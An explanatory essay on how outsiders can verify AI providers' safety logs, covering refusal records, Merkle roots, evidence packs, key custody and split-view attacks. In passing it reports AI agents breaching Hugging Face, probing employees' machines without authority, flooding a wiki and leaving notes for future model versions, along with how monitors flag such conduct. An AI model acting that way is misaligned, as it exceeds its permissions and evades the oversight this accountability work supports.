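# Who should be able to verify an AI provider's safety logs

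## What AI providers' safety logs record and why outsiders want to check them

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI system, such as a chatbot, an image generator or an agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer over many steps). The provider's safety log records what people ask these systems, what the systems produce or refuse, where they fail, what agents do and how the provider's safeguards respond. Engineers use the log to find faults, and investigators consult it after something has gone wrong. A verifier is anyone outside the provider's control who checks the log, such as an auditor, a regulator, a researcher or a user. As of late 2026, most verifiers see what the provider chooses to show them and have few ways to test it.

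### What the logs hold

Refusals make the shortest records. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) gives a sample from an imaginary image generator. SCITT is an internet architecture for entering signed statements in a log that outsiders can check. In the sample, an ATTEMPT entry records that a request containing text and a picture arrived, which model received it and which content policy applied. A DENY entry one second later gives the category "non-consensual intimate imagery", a risk score of 0.94 out of 1 and the reason "Content policy violation detected". Neither entry contains the request itself. The design is one person's working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, and Kamimura knows of no outside implementation. The sample therefore shows what a checkable refusal log could look like, but it isn't evidence of what any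 provider keeps today.

Output logs are far larger because they contain the conversations. Each ChatGPT record consists of a user's prompts and the model's replies, and OpenAI keeps tens of billions of these records in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

Safeguards also produce records. Many safeguards are classifiers, programs that sort requests, replies or actions into acceptable and suspect. OpenAI also runs a monitor that reviews the reasoning and actions of customers' agents and issues alerts. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for those customers, an alert includes an error type, the identifiers of the request and the response, a yes-or-no field for whether the system paused the request, and sometimes a category of concern.

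An agent transcript records what an AI agent does at each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log an agent's inputs, each tool call with its settings and results, and the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. OpenAI has described the sort of episode such a transcript captures. A model working inside the company found that a computing resource had disappeared. It then logged in to other machines assigned to the same employee and, without a good reason, tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. OpenAI judged the episode low severity.

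Incident records combine alerts, transcripts and staff decisions into a dated account of one event. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) does this for the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, an AI hosting company. OpenAI's reporting on the attack also covers events on 27 June, weeks earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, responders traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue.

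### The provider keeps the record of its own conduct

The company being examined writes the log, stores it and chooses what to hand over. This is a conflict of interest even if everyone involved is honest, because the company's judgment of what is relevant affects what a verifier can find.

News organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted to see ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), the company changed course in October 2025 and proposed to run keyword searches on the sample and produce only the conversations that touched the plaintiffs' works. OpenAI argued that the rest were irrelevant and that handing them over would invade its users' privacy. The magistrate judge found that conversations without any copied text could also bear on the case, because they might show whether ChatGPT's answers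 compete with the originals. In January 2026 a district judge upheld her order to produce the whole sample, stripped of identifying details. OpenAI's privacy argument had substance, and the court called the users' interests "sincere". But the searches would have removed evidence that the plaintiffs were entitled to see, and nobody reading the remaining conversations could have told what was missing.

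The same plaintiffs later accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and concealing its search tools (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denies breaking any order to preserve evidence (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

Providers also decide when to disclose incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that OpenAI and other firms have often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

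This doesn't mean that every provider's log is suspect. OpenAI itself published the 27 June alert, even though it embarrasses the company. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method OpenAI uses to search its own conversation logs for faults that its tests missed. But outsiders cannot always tell an honest log from a doctored one. Kamimura created the refusal design because, during the Grok image incident of January 2026, outsiders could not test the provider's claim that its moderation was working.

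### Hashes, signatures and Merkle roots

Cryptography offers a partial remedy that rests on a few simple tools. One is the hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. This string, called a hash, serves as a fingerprint of the text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a quite different one. The hash of the request in Kamimura's sample begins 7f83b165, as does the hash of the phrase "Hello World!" under the widely used function SHA-256. Nobody knows how to work back from a hash to the text, but anyone who guesses the text can confirm the guess by hashing it.

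A Merkle root is one hash that stands for a whole set of records. Take a log of four requests, of which the system refused the first and third and answered the second and fourth. To keep the arithmetic small, let every hash be a two-digit number, and suppose that the four records hash to 14, 57, 38 and 91. The records then go together in pairs. As a toy rule for hashing a pair, multiply the first number by three and the second by seven, add the results and keep the last two digits:

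- 14 and 57 give 42 + 399 = 441, so 41.
- 38 and 91 give 114 + 637 = 751, so 51.
- 41 and 51 give 123 + 357 = 480, so the Merkle root is 80.

Suppose someone changes the third record from "refused" to "answered", and its hash changes from 38 to 65. The second pair now gives 32, and the root becomes 47. A verifier who wrote down the old root, 80, last month can recompute the root from today's log and see that the two logs differ. With two-digit hashes, a forger would soon find a false record that also leads to 80. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and no known method finds such a match.

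A digital signature shows who vouches for the data. The provider signs with a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Once the provider has signed the root 80 and given it to someone, it cannot credibly deny having committed to that log. But it can still rewrite its records and sign the root 47 as easily as it signed 80. Comparing the roots reveals the change only if somebody else has kept the earlier one.

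These tools are older than the AI systems people now propose to use them on. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which tests a way of storing AI policy decisions durably, credits Certificate Transparency with standardising Merkle commitments and signed roots. Certificate Transparency, specified in 2013, keeps public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

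### Four questions about a log

A verifier may ask four questions about a safety log. Each must be answered separately and requires different access.

| Question | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|
| Has anyone altered the record? | The record, the provider's verification key, and a Merkle root that someone other than the provider has kept |
| Is anything missing? | A count or copy of the events from a source outside the log |
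| Is the record true? | The contents behind the hashes, and a way to compare them with what the system did |
| Was the decision right? | The contents, the rules in force at the time, and what the people who decided knew |

Mathematical checks work best for detecting altered records, and a verifier can run them without understanding the records. Missing records are harder to detect. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log as one in which later changes, deletions and gaps are all detectable, but a working log may fall short of that. In *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for assistants that watch a user's screen, each entry carries a hash that links it to the previous entry. Checking these hashes reveals edits and reordering, but, as the paper acknowledges, the check also accepts an empty list or one whose end has been cut off.

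Kamimura's draft narrows the gap with a completeness invariant, the rule that every logged request must have exactly one logged outcome. The number of requests must equal the total number of answers, refusals and errors, so a request with no outcome can be detected. But the totals still match if the provider never logs a request or its outcome, or removes both before it computes a root. Only evidence from elsewhere, such as the user's own copy, can expose these omissions.

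A record can also be wrong even when it is intact and in its place. For example, OpenAI explains that when the field for a paused request in its customer alerts reads "true", the system has registered a block, but this does not confirm that the agent stopped or that anyone reversed its earlier actions. Kamimura likewise writes that a refusal entry establishes that the system reported a refusal, and when. A verifier has to examine the system itself to learn whether it withheld the picture.

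A hash cannot show whether a decision was right, because that is a matter of judgement. Suppose that the 27 June record is unaltered, complete and accurate, and that staff did receive the alert, look into it and let the evaluation run. Whether they were wrong to do so depends on what the alert contained, what OpenAI's rules required and how much risk an evaluation of this kind should carry. To judge that, a verifier would have to read the transcripts and talk to the people on call. Each question requires more intrusive access than the last, so verifiers learn least about safety from the checks that expose least about users and trade secrets.

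### Who wants to check

Auditors are outside specialists who examine a provider's systems by agreement with it, usually to find out whether its safeguards work. In November 2026 OpenAI announced such agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will see flagged behaviours and records of interventions, and will judge whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Auditors owe the public an honest finding, but they depend on the provider for access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but NPR's *OpenAI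 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

Regulators want to know whether a provider has broken the law or put the public at risk. They answer to legislatures, courts and, if elected, voters. Their questions extend well beyond a single event. After the Hugging Face attack, state attorneys general (2026) demanded that OpenAI preserve all its materials on any earlier intrusion by its models, and on any case in which a model had left notes apparently meant for future versions of itself. To see what a company has preserved, a regulator must make a further demand, such as a subpoena, and the company may still not reply in full. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable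 Relief*, filed in November 2026, presents one party's claims at the start of a lawsuit. It alleges that OpenAI responded to the office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

Independent researchers have no contract or subpoena to get them access to a provider's logs. They want to know how the systems behave and whether providers' public claims are true, and they answer to their peers and readers. They often rely on evidence found outside the provider's systems. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that a team led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki and rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms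 the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company had considered the episode similar to cases of misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developer intended) that it had already shared. The wiki's history preserves what the agents posted, but the instructions they were working under would be in OpenAI's logs.

Users mostly want to know why the system refused their request or what an agent did in their name. They are not accountable to anyone else for these inquiries, except when a business customer must explain an agent's actions to its own clients. The Singapore Consensus asks developers to build interfaces that let end users inspect agents' actions. OpenAI's monitoring alerts give customers much less detail, at most a category of concern and sometimes not even that. OpenAI tells customers that the alerts are not a complete audit history.

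## How an evidence pack is built and checked

An evidence pack is a bundle of log records that a provider gives to a verifier, together with the signatures, proofs and checksums needed to check them. The VeritasChain Standards Organization publishes one detailed proposal, CAP-SRP (the "SRP" stands for "Safe Refusal Provenance"), a specification for recording what content generators produce and refuse. VeritasChain's *CAP-SRP* (2026), a developer guide that also advertises the specification, explains it with program code. Kamimura, who works for the same organisation, adapts CAP-SRP records to SCITT in the draft on refusal events, which reached revision 03 in August 2026.

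### From request to receipt

When someone asks an image generator for a picture, the system writes an ATTEMPT record before it runs any safety check. The record contains an identifier, the time, the system's name, the type of input and a hash of the prompt. The order matters because a provider that wrote its records after the check could leave out requests the check handled badly.

The system then writes one outcome record: DENY if it refuses, GENERATE if it produces the picture, or ERROR if it fails. Each outcome record includes the identifier of its ATTEMPT. ERROR is a separate type so that a provider cannot pass off crashes as refusals and make its safeguards look stricter than they are.

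Kamimura lets these records omit the risk category, the score, the reason for a refusal, and the names of the model and the policy. A provider could therefore follow every rule and still hand over a log that shows how many requests it refused but not why or under which policy. The hash of the finished picture is optional too, and without it nobody can match a GENERATE record to a picture found online.

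The provider signs each record and sends it to a transparency service, a body that enters signed records in an append-only log. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, define how such a service works. Their document is the SCITT architecture itself, written mainly with software suppliers in mind. On receiving a record, the service takes five steps:

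1. It identifies whoever is submitting the record.
2. It checks the signature and the required header fields.
3. It applies its registration policy, the rules for what it accepts, which it must also enter in its own log.
4. It adds the record to the log.
5. It returns a receipt.

The receipt is a signed statement that contains an inclusion proof, a few hashes that show a given record is among those covered by a Merkle root. A verifier who has and trusts the service's verification key can check the receipt offline.

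A receipt proves that the service entered the record, not that the record is true. The service may never see the contents, because Birkholz and colleagues let a provider encrypt them or send only a hash. They accept that the design can't stop a dishonest provider from registering false records, but it does make the provider answerable for them, because the provider can't later deny or withdraw what it registered.

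How soon the provider registers its records matters as much as the order in which it writes them. Kamimura suggests daily registration for voluntary use, registration within minutes for regulated use, and within seconds for the highest assurance. The provider writes the timestamps itself, so if it registers once a day, it can rewrite the whole day's log before registering it, including the ATTEMPT records it supposedly made before any safety check. A receipt confirms the order only if the service registered the ATTEMPT before the system decided. When a safety check takes less than a second, even registration within seconds may be too late.

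### What the pack contains

Kamimura describes the pack only in outline. Yamakawa (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)*, a related draft on logs for high-risk AI, specifies its files in detail. Together the two drafts give these contents:

| Part | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Manifest | The pack's identifier and time range, the number of records of each type, a checksum for every file, and the Merkle root |
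| Records | The signed records, at most 10,000 to a file |
| Outside confirmations | Receipts from transparency services, or signed timestamps on the Merkle root |
| Merkle tree | The tree's structure and inclusion proofs for individual records |
| Completeness result | The provider's own count of attempts and outcomes |
| Keys | The verification keys for the signatures |
| Pack signature | A signature on the pack as a whole |

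A verifier should repeat the completeness count, because the provider did the original. The verifier should also check the keys against a second source, because anyone who forges a pack can enclose keys that match the forged signatures. In the *CAP-SRP* guide, the pack includes inclusion proofs for at most five records: the first, the last and up to three that the provider's software picks at random. These are useful as examples, but a verifier who has all the records can rebuild the whole tree.

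A regulator needs the provider's cooperation to verify a pack, although VeritasChain claims in the guide that no cooperation is needed. The provider assembles the pack. If the regulator wants to check whether a particular prompt is in the log, the provider must also disclose the secret value it mixed into the hash.

### The checks, in order

The *CAP-SRP* guide lists most of the checks, and Kamimura adds those on receipts and times. A verifier with a complete pack would proceed as follows:

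1. Recompute the checksum of each file and compare it with the manifest.
2. Recompute the hash of each record, and confirm that each record contains the hash of the one before it.
3. Check the provider's signature on each record.
4. Check the transparency service's receipt for each record.
5. Match every ATTEMPT to exactly one outcome, and confirm that no outcome has an earlier time than its ATTEMPT.
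6. Rebuild the Merkle tree and compare its root with the one in the manifest.
7. Test the inclusion proofs of any records that matter to the inquiry.
8. Compare the root with the one that an outside service received and timestamped.

Yamakawa puts the comparison with the outside root first, which makes sense because a provider that rewrites its log can sign a new root for it. The false log will then pass every check except a comparison with something the provider doesn't control, such as an old receipt or a timestamped root.

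The guide includes a program to run the checks, but it leaves some of them out. As printed, it never compares the root with an outside copy. If the user supplies no verification key, it also skips the signatures and doesn't recompute the records' hashes, yet it can still report an overall "PASS". Someone could then change a refusal into an output, leave the record's old hash in place and correct the file's checksum, and the program would accept the result. If the user does supply a key, every unaltered record would fail, because the logging code computes a record's hash before inserting that hash into the record, but the checking code recomputes it with that hash already inside. VeritasChain nevertheless prints sample output in which this check succeeds.

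### A log of eight records

A small example shows how the checks fit together. An image generator receives four requests, A to D. It produces pictures for A and D, refuses B and breaks down on C. The log then contains eight records, again with two-digit numbers as hashes:

| No. | Record | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ATTEMPT A | 23 |
| 2 | GENERATE A | 61 |
| 3 | ATTEMPT B | 47 |
| 4 | DENY B | 18 |
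| 5 | ATTEMPT C | 72 |
| 6 | ERROR C | 32 |
| 7 | ATTEMPT D | 54 |
| 8 | GENERATE D | 89 |

The completeness invariant holds because the four attempts match four outcomes: two outputs, one refusal and one error. If the provider deletes record 4, only three outcomes remain for the four attempts, and the verifier knows that something is missing. If it deletes records 3 and 4 together, three attempts and three outcomes (two outputs and one error) remain, so the totals match again and this check does not detect the deletion.

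The verifier can't rely on totals alone, even when all eight records are present. If the DENY record carried the identifier of request A by mistake, there would still be four attempts and four outcomes, but A would have two outcomes and B none. The verifier must therefore match the records one by one. According to Kamimura, an attempt without an outcome may be a gap in the log or a request still in progress, an outcome without an attempt points to a fabricated record or a logging failure, and two outcomes for one attempt mean that the data are corrupt.

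VeritasChain claims that the invariant must hold for any period a verifier chooses, but an accurate log will fail if the period ends between a request and its answer. Yamakawa therefore allows a grace period, normally 60 seconds and never more than 300. After that, the verifier should treat an unanswered attempt as a violation, although the system may close it with an automatic timeout error. Human review, which Kamimura gives as a reason for late outcomes, can take longer than this limit. If a reviewer takes ten minutes to refuse a request, the log will either show a violation or contain both a timeout and a refusal for the same attempt.

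The Merkle tree comes next, by the same toy rule as before (three times the first number plus seven times the second, last two digits only):

- Records 1 and 2: 69 + 427 = 496, so 96.
- Records 3 and 4: 141 + 126 = 267, so 67.
- Records 5 and 6: 216 + 224 = 440, so 40.
- Records 7 and 8: 162 + 623 = 785, so 85.
- The first half of the log, from 96 and 67: 288 + 469 = 757, so 57.
- The second half, from 40 and 85: 120 + 595 = 715, so 15.
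- The Merkle root, from 57 and 15: 171 + 105 = 276, so 76.

Suppose the person who made request B wants to confirm that the log contains the refusal. The provider gives them record 4 and three hashes: 47, 96 and 15. Record 4 hashes to 18. Combining 47 with 18 gives 67, combining 96 with 67 gives 57, and combining 57 with 15 gives 76, which is the published root. The refusal is therefore in the log, and the person has learned nothing about the other requests except three hashes. Birkholz and colleagues print a receipt that also has three hashes, for a log of eight entries.

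If the provider later changes record 4 from DENY to GENERATE, the hash of the record changes, say from 18 to 39. The hash of its pair becomes 14, the hash of the first half becomes 86 and the root becomes 63. The tree's other eleven hashes stay the same. Comparing the roots detects this change, but the completeness invariant doesn't, because 4 = 3 + 0 + 1 also balances.

An inclusion proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, and each level has half as many hashes as the one below, so the proof for a log of *n* records contains at most log₂(*n*) hashes, rounded up. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof for one record among ten million contains 24 hashes, or 768 bytes, and the proof for one among 20 billion contains 35 hashes, or 1,120 bytes. The size of a provider's log therefore doesn't make it hard to prove that one record is in it.

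Everyone must build the tree by the same rules, but the proposals differ. Yamakawa follows Certificate Transparency, which puts one marker byte in front of a record and a different one in front of a pair before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off the hash of a pair as the hash of a record. The *CAP-SRP* code has no such markers. It also repeats the last record to fill the gap when the number of records isn't a power of two, so a log of seven records has the same root as a log of eight that repeats the seventh. Two honest verifiers who each follow a different document will compute different roots from the same records.

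### Showing that a log has only grown

An inclusion proof covers one record in one version of the log, but the provider keeps adding records, and each addition changes the root. A verifier who kept last month's root therefore needs a consistency proof, which consists of hashes showing that this month's log extends last month's without changing it.

Suppose that a verifier looked at the log after six records. The root at that point combined 57, for the first four records, with 40, for the next two: 171 + 280 = 451, so 51. The log now has eight records and the root 76. To prove that it has only grown, the provider hands over 57, 40 and 85. The verifier uses them twice:

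- 57 and 40 give 51, the old root.
- 40 and 85 give 15, and then 57 and 15 give 76, the new root.

Both calculations use the same hash, 57, for the first four records and the same hash, 40, for the next two, so none of the first six records can have changed. If the provider had altered the refusal of request B, the hash for the first four records would be 86, and combining 86 with 40 would give 38 instead of 51.

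The verifier checks the proof without seeing the records. Proving that a log of ten million records contains any given earlier version takes at most 25 hashes. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) uses this kind of proof for logs of website certificates.

In SCITT, however, a verifier may not be able to get a consistency proof, because Birkholz and colleagues require receipts to support inclusion proofs but make consistency proofs optional. If a service doesn't offer them, the verifier must get the whole log and replay it from the first entry, which takes far more data and requires permission to read the log.

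### Storing the record before releasing the answer

None of these proofs helps if the record no longer exists. The fastest system sends its answer before storing the record, but if the machine crashes in between, the user has an answer that isn't in the log. Storing the record first closes this gap but slows the system down, and *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* measures the slowdown.

The prototype in that paper checks each request against a simple text-matching policy, writes a record of the decision and returns a signed receipt. The receipt states whether the record had reached permanent storage by then. The main test used one Apple M4 Pro computer, with prompts of 2,048 bytes and four workers handling requests at once. Each figure is the median of 20 runs of 1,000 requests:

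| What happened before the answer | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only | 0.0009 milliseconds | 1.7 million |
| Policy check and signed record, not yet in permanent storage | 0.14 milliseconds | 27,193 |
| Policy check and signed record in permanent storage | 16.0 milliseconds | about 242 |

The system was about 112 times slower when it waited for storage than when it signed a record and stored it later. Adding workers didn't help, because the system stores records one at a time to keep them in order. Extra workers only lengthened the queue, and the median wait rose from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to 32 with eight. The cryptography took little time by comparison. The prototype put 100,000 records under one signed Merkle root in 97 milliseconds, and a verifier could check an inclusion proof in 4 millionths of a second.

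An extra 16 milliseconds would hardly matter to users, since it would add less than one per cent to the 2 to 10 seconds that VeritasChain gives for generating an image. The limit on volume is a bigger problem. A refusal log needs two records per request, so at this speed a single log could cover about 121 requests a second, or ten million a day. A large provider would have to run many logs in parallel, and a verifier would have to keep track of a root for each.

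VeritasChain claims in its *CAP-SRP* guide that logging adds less than 2 milliseconds to a request. The logger in the guide keeps its records in working memory and writes them to disk only when someone generates an evidence pack. Logging a request therefore skips the slow step of writing to disk, and a crash would erase any records not yet written.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* is by one independent researcher and covers one machine and one simple policy. It leaves out the time to send a record over a network, so registering with a transparency service would add to the delay. Faster storage or a different design could reduce it. The figures are evidence of a measurable delay, but they don't predict how long it would be for a large provider.

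The prototype also gives its receipt to the caller. If the record later disappears, the caller can show the receipt and demand the matching record with its inclusion proof. In Kamimura's design, the transparency service sends its receipt to whoever registered the record, normally the provider. Nothing requires the provider to pass it on, so a user whose request the system refused may have no proof that the request existed.

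### The proposal's standing

The SCITT architecture is an IETF Proposed Standard, which means that it went through public review and represents the organisation's consensus. Kamimura's individual draft and Yamakawa's draft both build on that architecture, but neither has IETF approval. Kamimura's draft will expire on 3 February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it, and Yamakawa's carried an expiry date of 28 August 2026.

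The evidence pack has also become less central to the refusal draft. An earlier revision of Kamimura's *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs* adopted the pack from CAP-SRP and added Bronze, Silver and Gold conformance levels. Revision 03 drops the levels and describes the pack in an appendix as not required for conformance. A provider could therefore follow the current draft fully without producing a pack.

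There is little evidence that anyone uses the design. VeritasChain itself wrote in February 2026 that no AI provider could yet produce records of this kind, and revision 03 names no provider that has adopted the design since. The only outside feedback Kamimura acknowledges came from the SCITT Working Group. It mainly concerned the draft's scope and its separation of meaning from file format, and did not amount to a security review.

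## Who should hold the keys and the Merkle roots

Every check on an evidence pack relies on a key or a root, so a verifier has little reason to trust a passing result without knowing who controls them. A provider that holds all the keys and roots can produce a false log that passes, and an outsider that holds them all can sign records in the provider's name or read its users' conversations. The division below prevents both.

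| Item | Who should hold it | What goes wrong if the provider alone holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | The provider, in hardware that never releases the key | The provider can rewrite its log and sign it again. It must hold this key anyway, so protection has to come from the roots |
| Verification key | Everyone, from a source other than the pack | Nobody else can tell the provider's signature from a forger's |
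| Transparency service's signing key | An operator independent of the provider | The provider can give itself a receipt for any version of the log |
| Time-stamp authority's signing key | An independent authority, preferably several | The provider can backdate a root |
| Opening keys | Provider, auditor and regulator, with one share each, so that any two can open a record | The provider can refuse to open a record, or lose the key |
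| Table linking pseudonyms to people | Provider staff who don't run the log, with an encrypted copy outside | The provider can delete or change the link between a record and an account |
| Merkle roots | Independent witnesses and anyone who may later need to check the log | The provider can replace the log and its root together |

No standard prescribes this entire division. Kamimura recommends parts of it for the most demanding uses, including special hardware for signing keys and more than one transparency service.

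### A pack cannot vouch for its own keys

In Kamimura's design the AI system has its own signing identity, so in practice the provider's servers sign the records. Nobody else should have a copy of the signing key. If a regulator had one, the provider could disown any embarrassing record by claiming that the regulator had signed it. A hardware security module, which signs data without releasing the key, prevents thieves and employees from copying it, but the provider still decides what the module signs.

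The verification key is public, so the risk is that a verifier uses the wrong one. Suppose someone intercepts the pack for the image generator with eight records and changes record 4, the refusal of request B, into an output, which changes the root from 76 to 63. The forger can't sign as the provider, but can create a new pair of keys, sign all eight records and the root again, and enclose the new verification key. The forger can also invent a transparency service and its receipts. A verifier who uses the enclosed keys will find valid signatures, a balanced count and a matching root, but these show only that the pack is internally consistent.

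The prototype in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* does not accept a key as genuine just because it came with a signature, so the auditor must obtain the key elsewhere. The provider could publish the key on its website, but it could also change the key there without telling anyone, or show different keys to different visitors. A public register run by a regulator would be safer. It would need to mark stolen keys and keep old keys with their dates of use, because a verifier in 2029 may have to check a record from 2026. The paper leaves the replacement and withdrawal of keys to future work.

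### The root must leave before the dispute begins

A trustworthy verification key stops outsiders from forging the provider's log, but the provider can still rewrite the log and sign the new root with its own key. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes the same weakness in a log of AI agents that run on a user's own computer. Anyone with full control of the machine, which could include the user, can stop the logging program, edit the stored records and rebuild the Merkle tree. Someone who does not control the log therefore has to keep the root.

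Whoever holds the root must also receive it before the provider knows which records matter. Suppose the provider sends the root 76 to a regulator on 31 January, and a complaint about request B arrives in March. The provider can no longer change record 4 without the regulator noticing. But if the regulator asks for a root only in March, the provider can change record 4 first and send the new root, 63. The regulator will find nothing wrong, because every inclusion proof will lead to 63 and every later consistency proof will start from it.

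An outside copy of the root also exposes a rollback, in which the provider restores an old, genuine version of the log and presents it as complete. After six records, the example log had the root 51. A provider that wanted to hide request D could present only those six records, with genuine signatures and a balanced count. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* doesn't defend against this. A regulator who held the later root, 76, would know that a later version had existed.

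Roots take up very little storage, about 280 kilobytes for a year of hourly roots. A provider that runs many logs in parallel can hash their roots together and publish a single one. A root also reveals nothing about what users wrote, so the provider has no privacy reason to withhold it.

### Time-stamps and backdating

Since the provider dates its own records, it can write one in March and date it 14 January.

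A time-stamp authority removes some of this freedom. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, the provider sends the authority a hash of the root. The authority adds the time from its own clock, signs the hash and time together, and returns them as a token. It never sees the log. Anyone with the authority's verification key can later confirm that the hash existed by the stated time. If the authority stamped 76 on 31 January, the provider can still rewrite record 4 in March, but it can't get a January time-stamp for 63.

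The token doesn't show that 76 was the only root. A provider that expected trouble could prepare two logs in January, ask the authority to stamp both 76 and 63, and decide in March which log to present. The standard doesn't require the authority to publish what it stamps or to check whether a customer has already sent another root for the same period. The provider also normally keeps the tokens, so it can withhold one that contradicts its account. A time-stamp therefore doesn't replace sending the root to outsiders. It is most useful to a verifier who arrives later and needs to check whether an outsider's copy is as old as the outsider claims.

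Whoever holds the timestamping authority's signing key can put any date on any hash, so the provider must not run the authority. Kamimura suggests adding more authorities. If the verifier requires a token from each, a forger needs every authority's key.

### Split views

A provider or transparency service could keep two versions of a log and show each to different people. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018), a paper on website certificates, calls this a split view.

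Suppose the image generator did produce the picture in request B, against the provider's policy, and the provider and the transparency service agree to hide this from the regulator. The user has the picture, so the provider and the service show the user a log in which record 4 is GENERATE, with the hash 39. They show the regulator a log in which record 4 is DENY, with the hash 18. Both proofs also use the hashes 47, 96 and 15, and from them the user computes the root 63 and the regulator computes the root 76.

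Both proofs are correct, and the service signed both roots with its genuine key. It can extend each version for years and supply valid consistency proofs within that version. *CertLedger* (2018) describes the same attack on logs of website certificates. The victim checks a fake certificate against the false version while the log's monitors check the genuine one, so neither finds a fault.

The user and the regulator can expose the deception by comparing roots, and the user doesn't have to reveal what they asked for. In Certificate Transparency, the log signs the number of entries together with the root, so two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove misconduct, and anyone can check that proof.

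Engineers call this exchange of roots gossip. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) argues for it because a log is itself a new party that must be trusted, so adding one only moves the problem of trust. Its example is a government that attacks its own citizens' connections, controls the log and tries to stop anyone from reporting the attack. Gossip can fail against an opponent this strong. According to *Contour* (2017), an attacker who controls all of a verifier's communications can block the exchange. The attacker can also wait for devices to discard the evidence, because in the protocol proposed for certificates each device keeps only a limited pool of items. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* proposes that routers and similar equipment collect signed roots as they pass through the network. The log's operator then can't tell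 who is checking the roots, so it has difficulty keeping its false versions of the log consistent.

Regulators and research groups that check AI logs could compare roots by telephone or print them in a newspaper, and few providers could prevent it. But regulators and auditors are few and well known, so a provider can recognise each one and prepare a separate version of the log for it. Users are harder to anticipate, though they can help only if they receive receipts. The simplest defence is for every verifier to publish each root on the day it arrives.

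### Witnesses

Gossip reveals a split view after somebody has relied on it, but witnesses can prevent one because verifiers refuse any root that lacks the witnesses' signatures. Before signing, each witness checks a consistency proof from the last root it signed to the new one, or replays the whole log if the service doesn't offer such proofs.

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) added witness signatures to Google's certificate log server. The witnesses sign each published root rather than each entry, because signing every entry on a busy log could create too much traffic. Newer software can check the signatures without contacting anyone, and older software can ignore them. Checking them offline protects a user even if an attacker has stolen the keys of a certificate issuer and a few logs, and is blocking the user's connection to the uncompromised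 logs.

The number of signatures required makes a large difference. Let there be *n* witnesses, of whom *k* must sign. To create a split view, a dishonest service needs *k* signatures on each of two conflicting roots, or 2*k* in total. Honest witnesses sign only one of the two, while dishonest ones sign both. With *f* dishonest witnesses, at most *n* + *f* signatures are available, so a split view requires *f* to be at least 2*k* − *n*. For five witnesses this gives:

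| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Absent witnesses that stop the log |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

A simple majority is therefore a poor choice, since one dishonest witness can defeat it. Requiring all five gives the best protection, but then any one of them can halt the log by going offline. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, warns that logs can stop in this way when there are too few witnesses.

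*SoK* mentions that certificate logs could act as witnesses for one another. AI providers could do the same, and a competitor has little reason to cover up another company's misconduct. However, competitors may share an interest in light scrutiny, so it would be sensible to include universities and public bodies as witnesses too, preferably in more than one country. Kamimura's design on its own offers no protection if the provider and the transparency service collude. Independent witnesses would stop them from rewriting records under a root the witnesses had already signed, but not from omitting events in the first place.

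### What Certificate Transparency shows

Certificate Transparency puts much of this into practice for the web. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates that vouch for which key belongs to which website. If one of them issues a false certificate, an attacker can impersonate the site. Certificate Transparency makes certificates public so that site owners can find any they never requested, though it can't stop false ones from being issued. The certificate authority submits each certificate to public logs, the logs return signed receipts, and browsers reject certificates without them. By 2018, according to *SoK*, more than 60 per cent of Chrome users' encrypted page loads came with at least two valid receipts.

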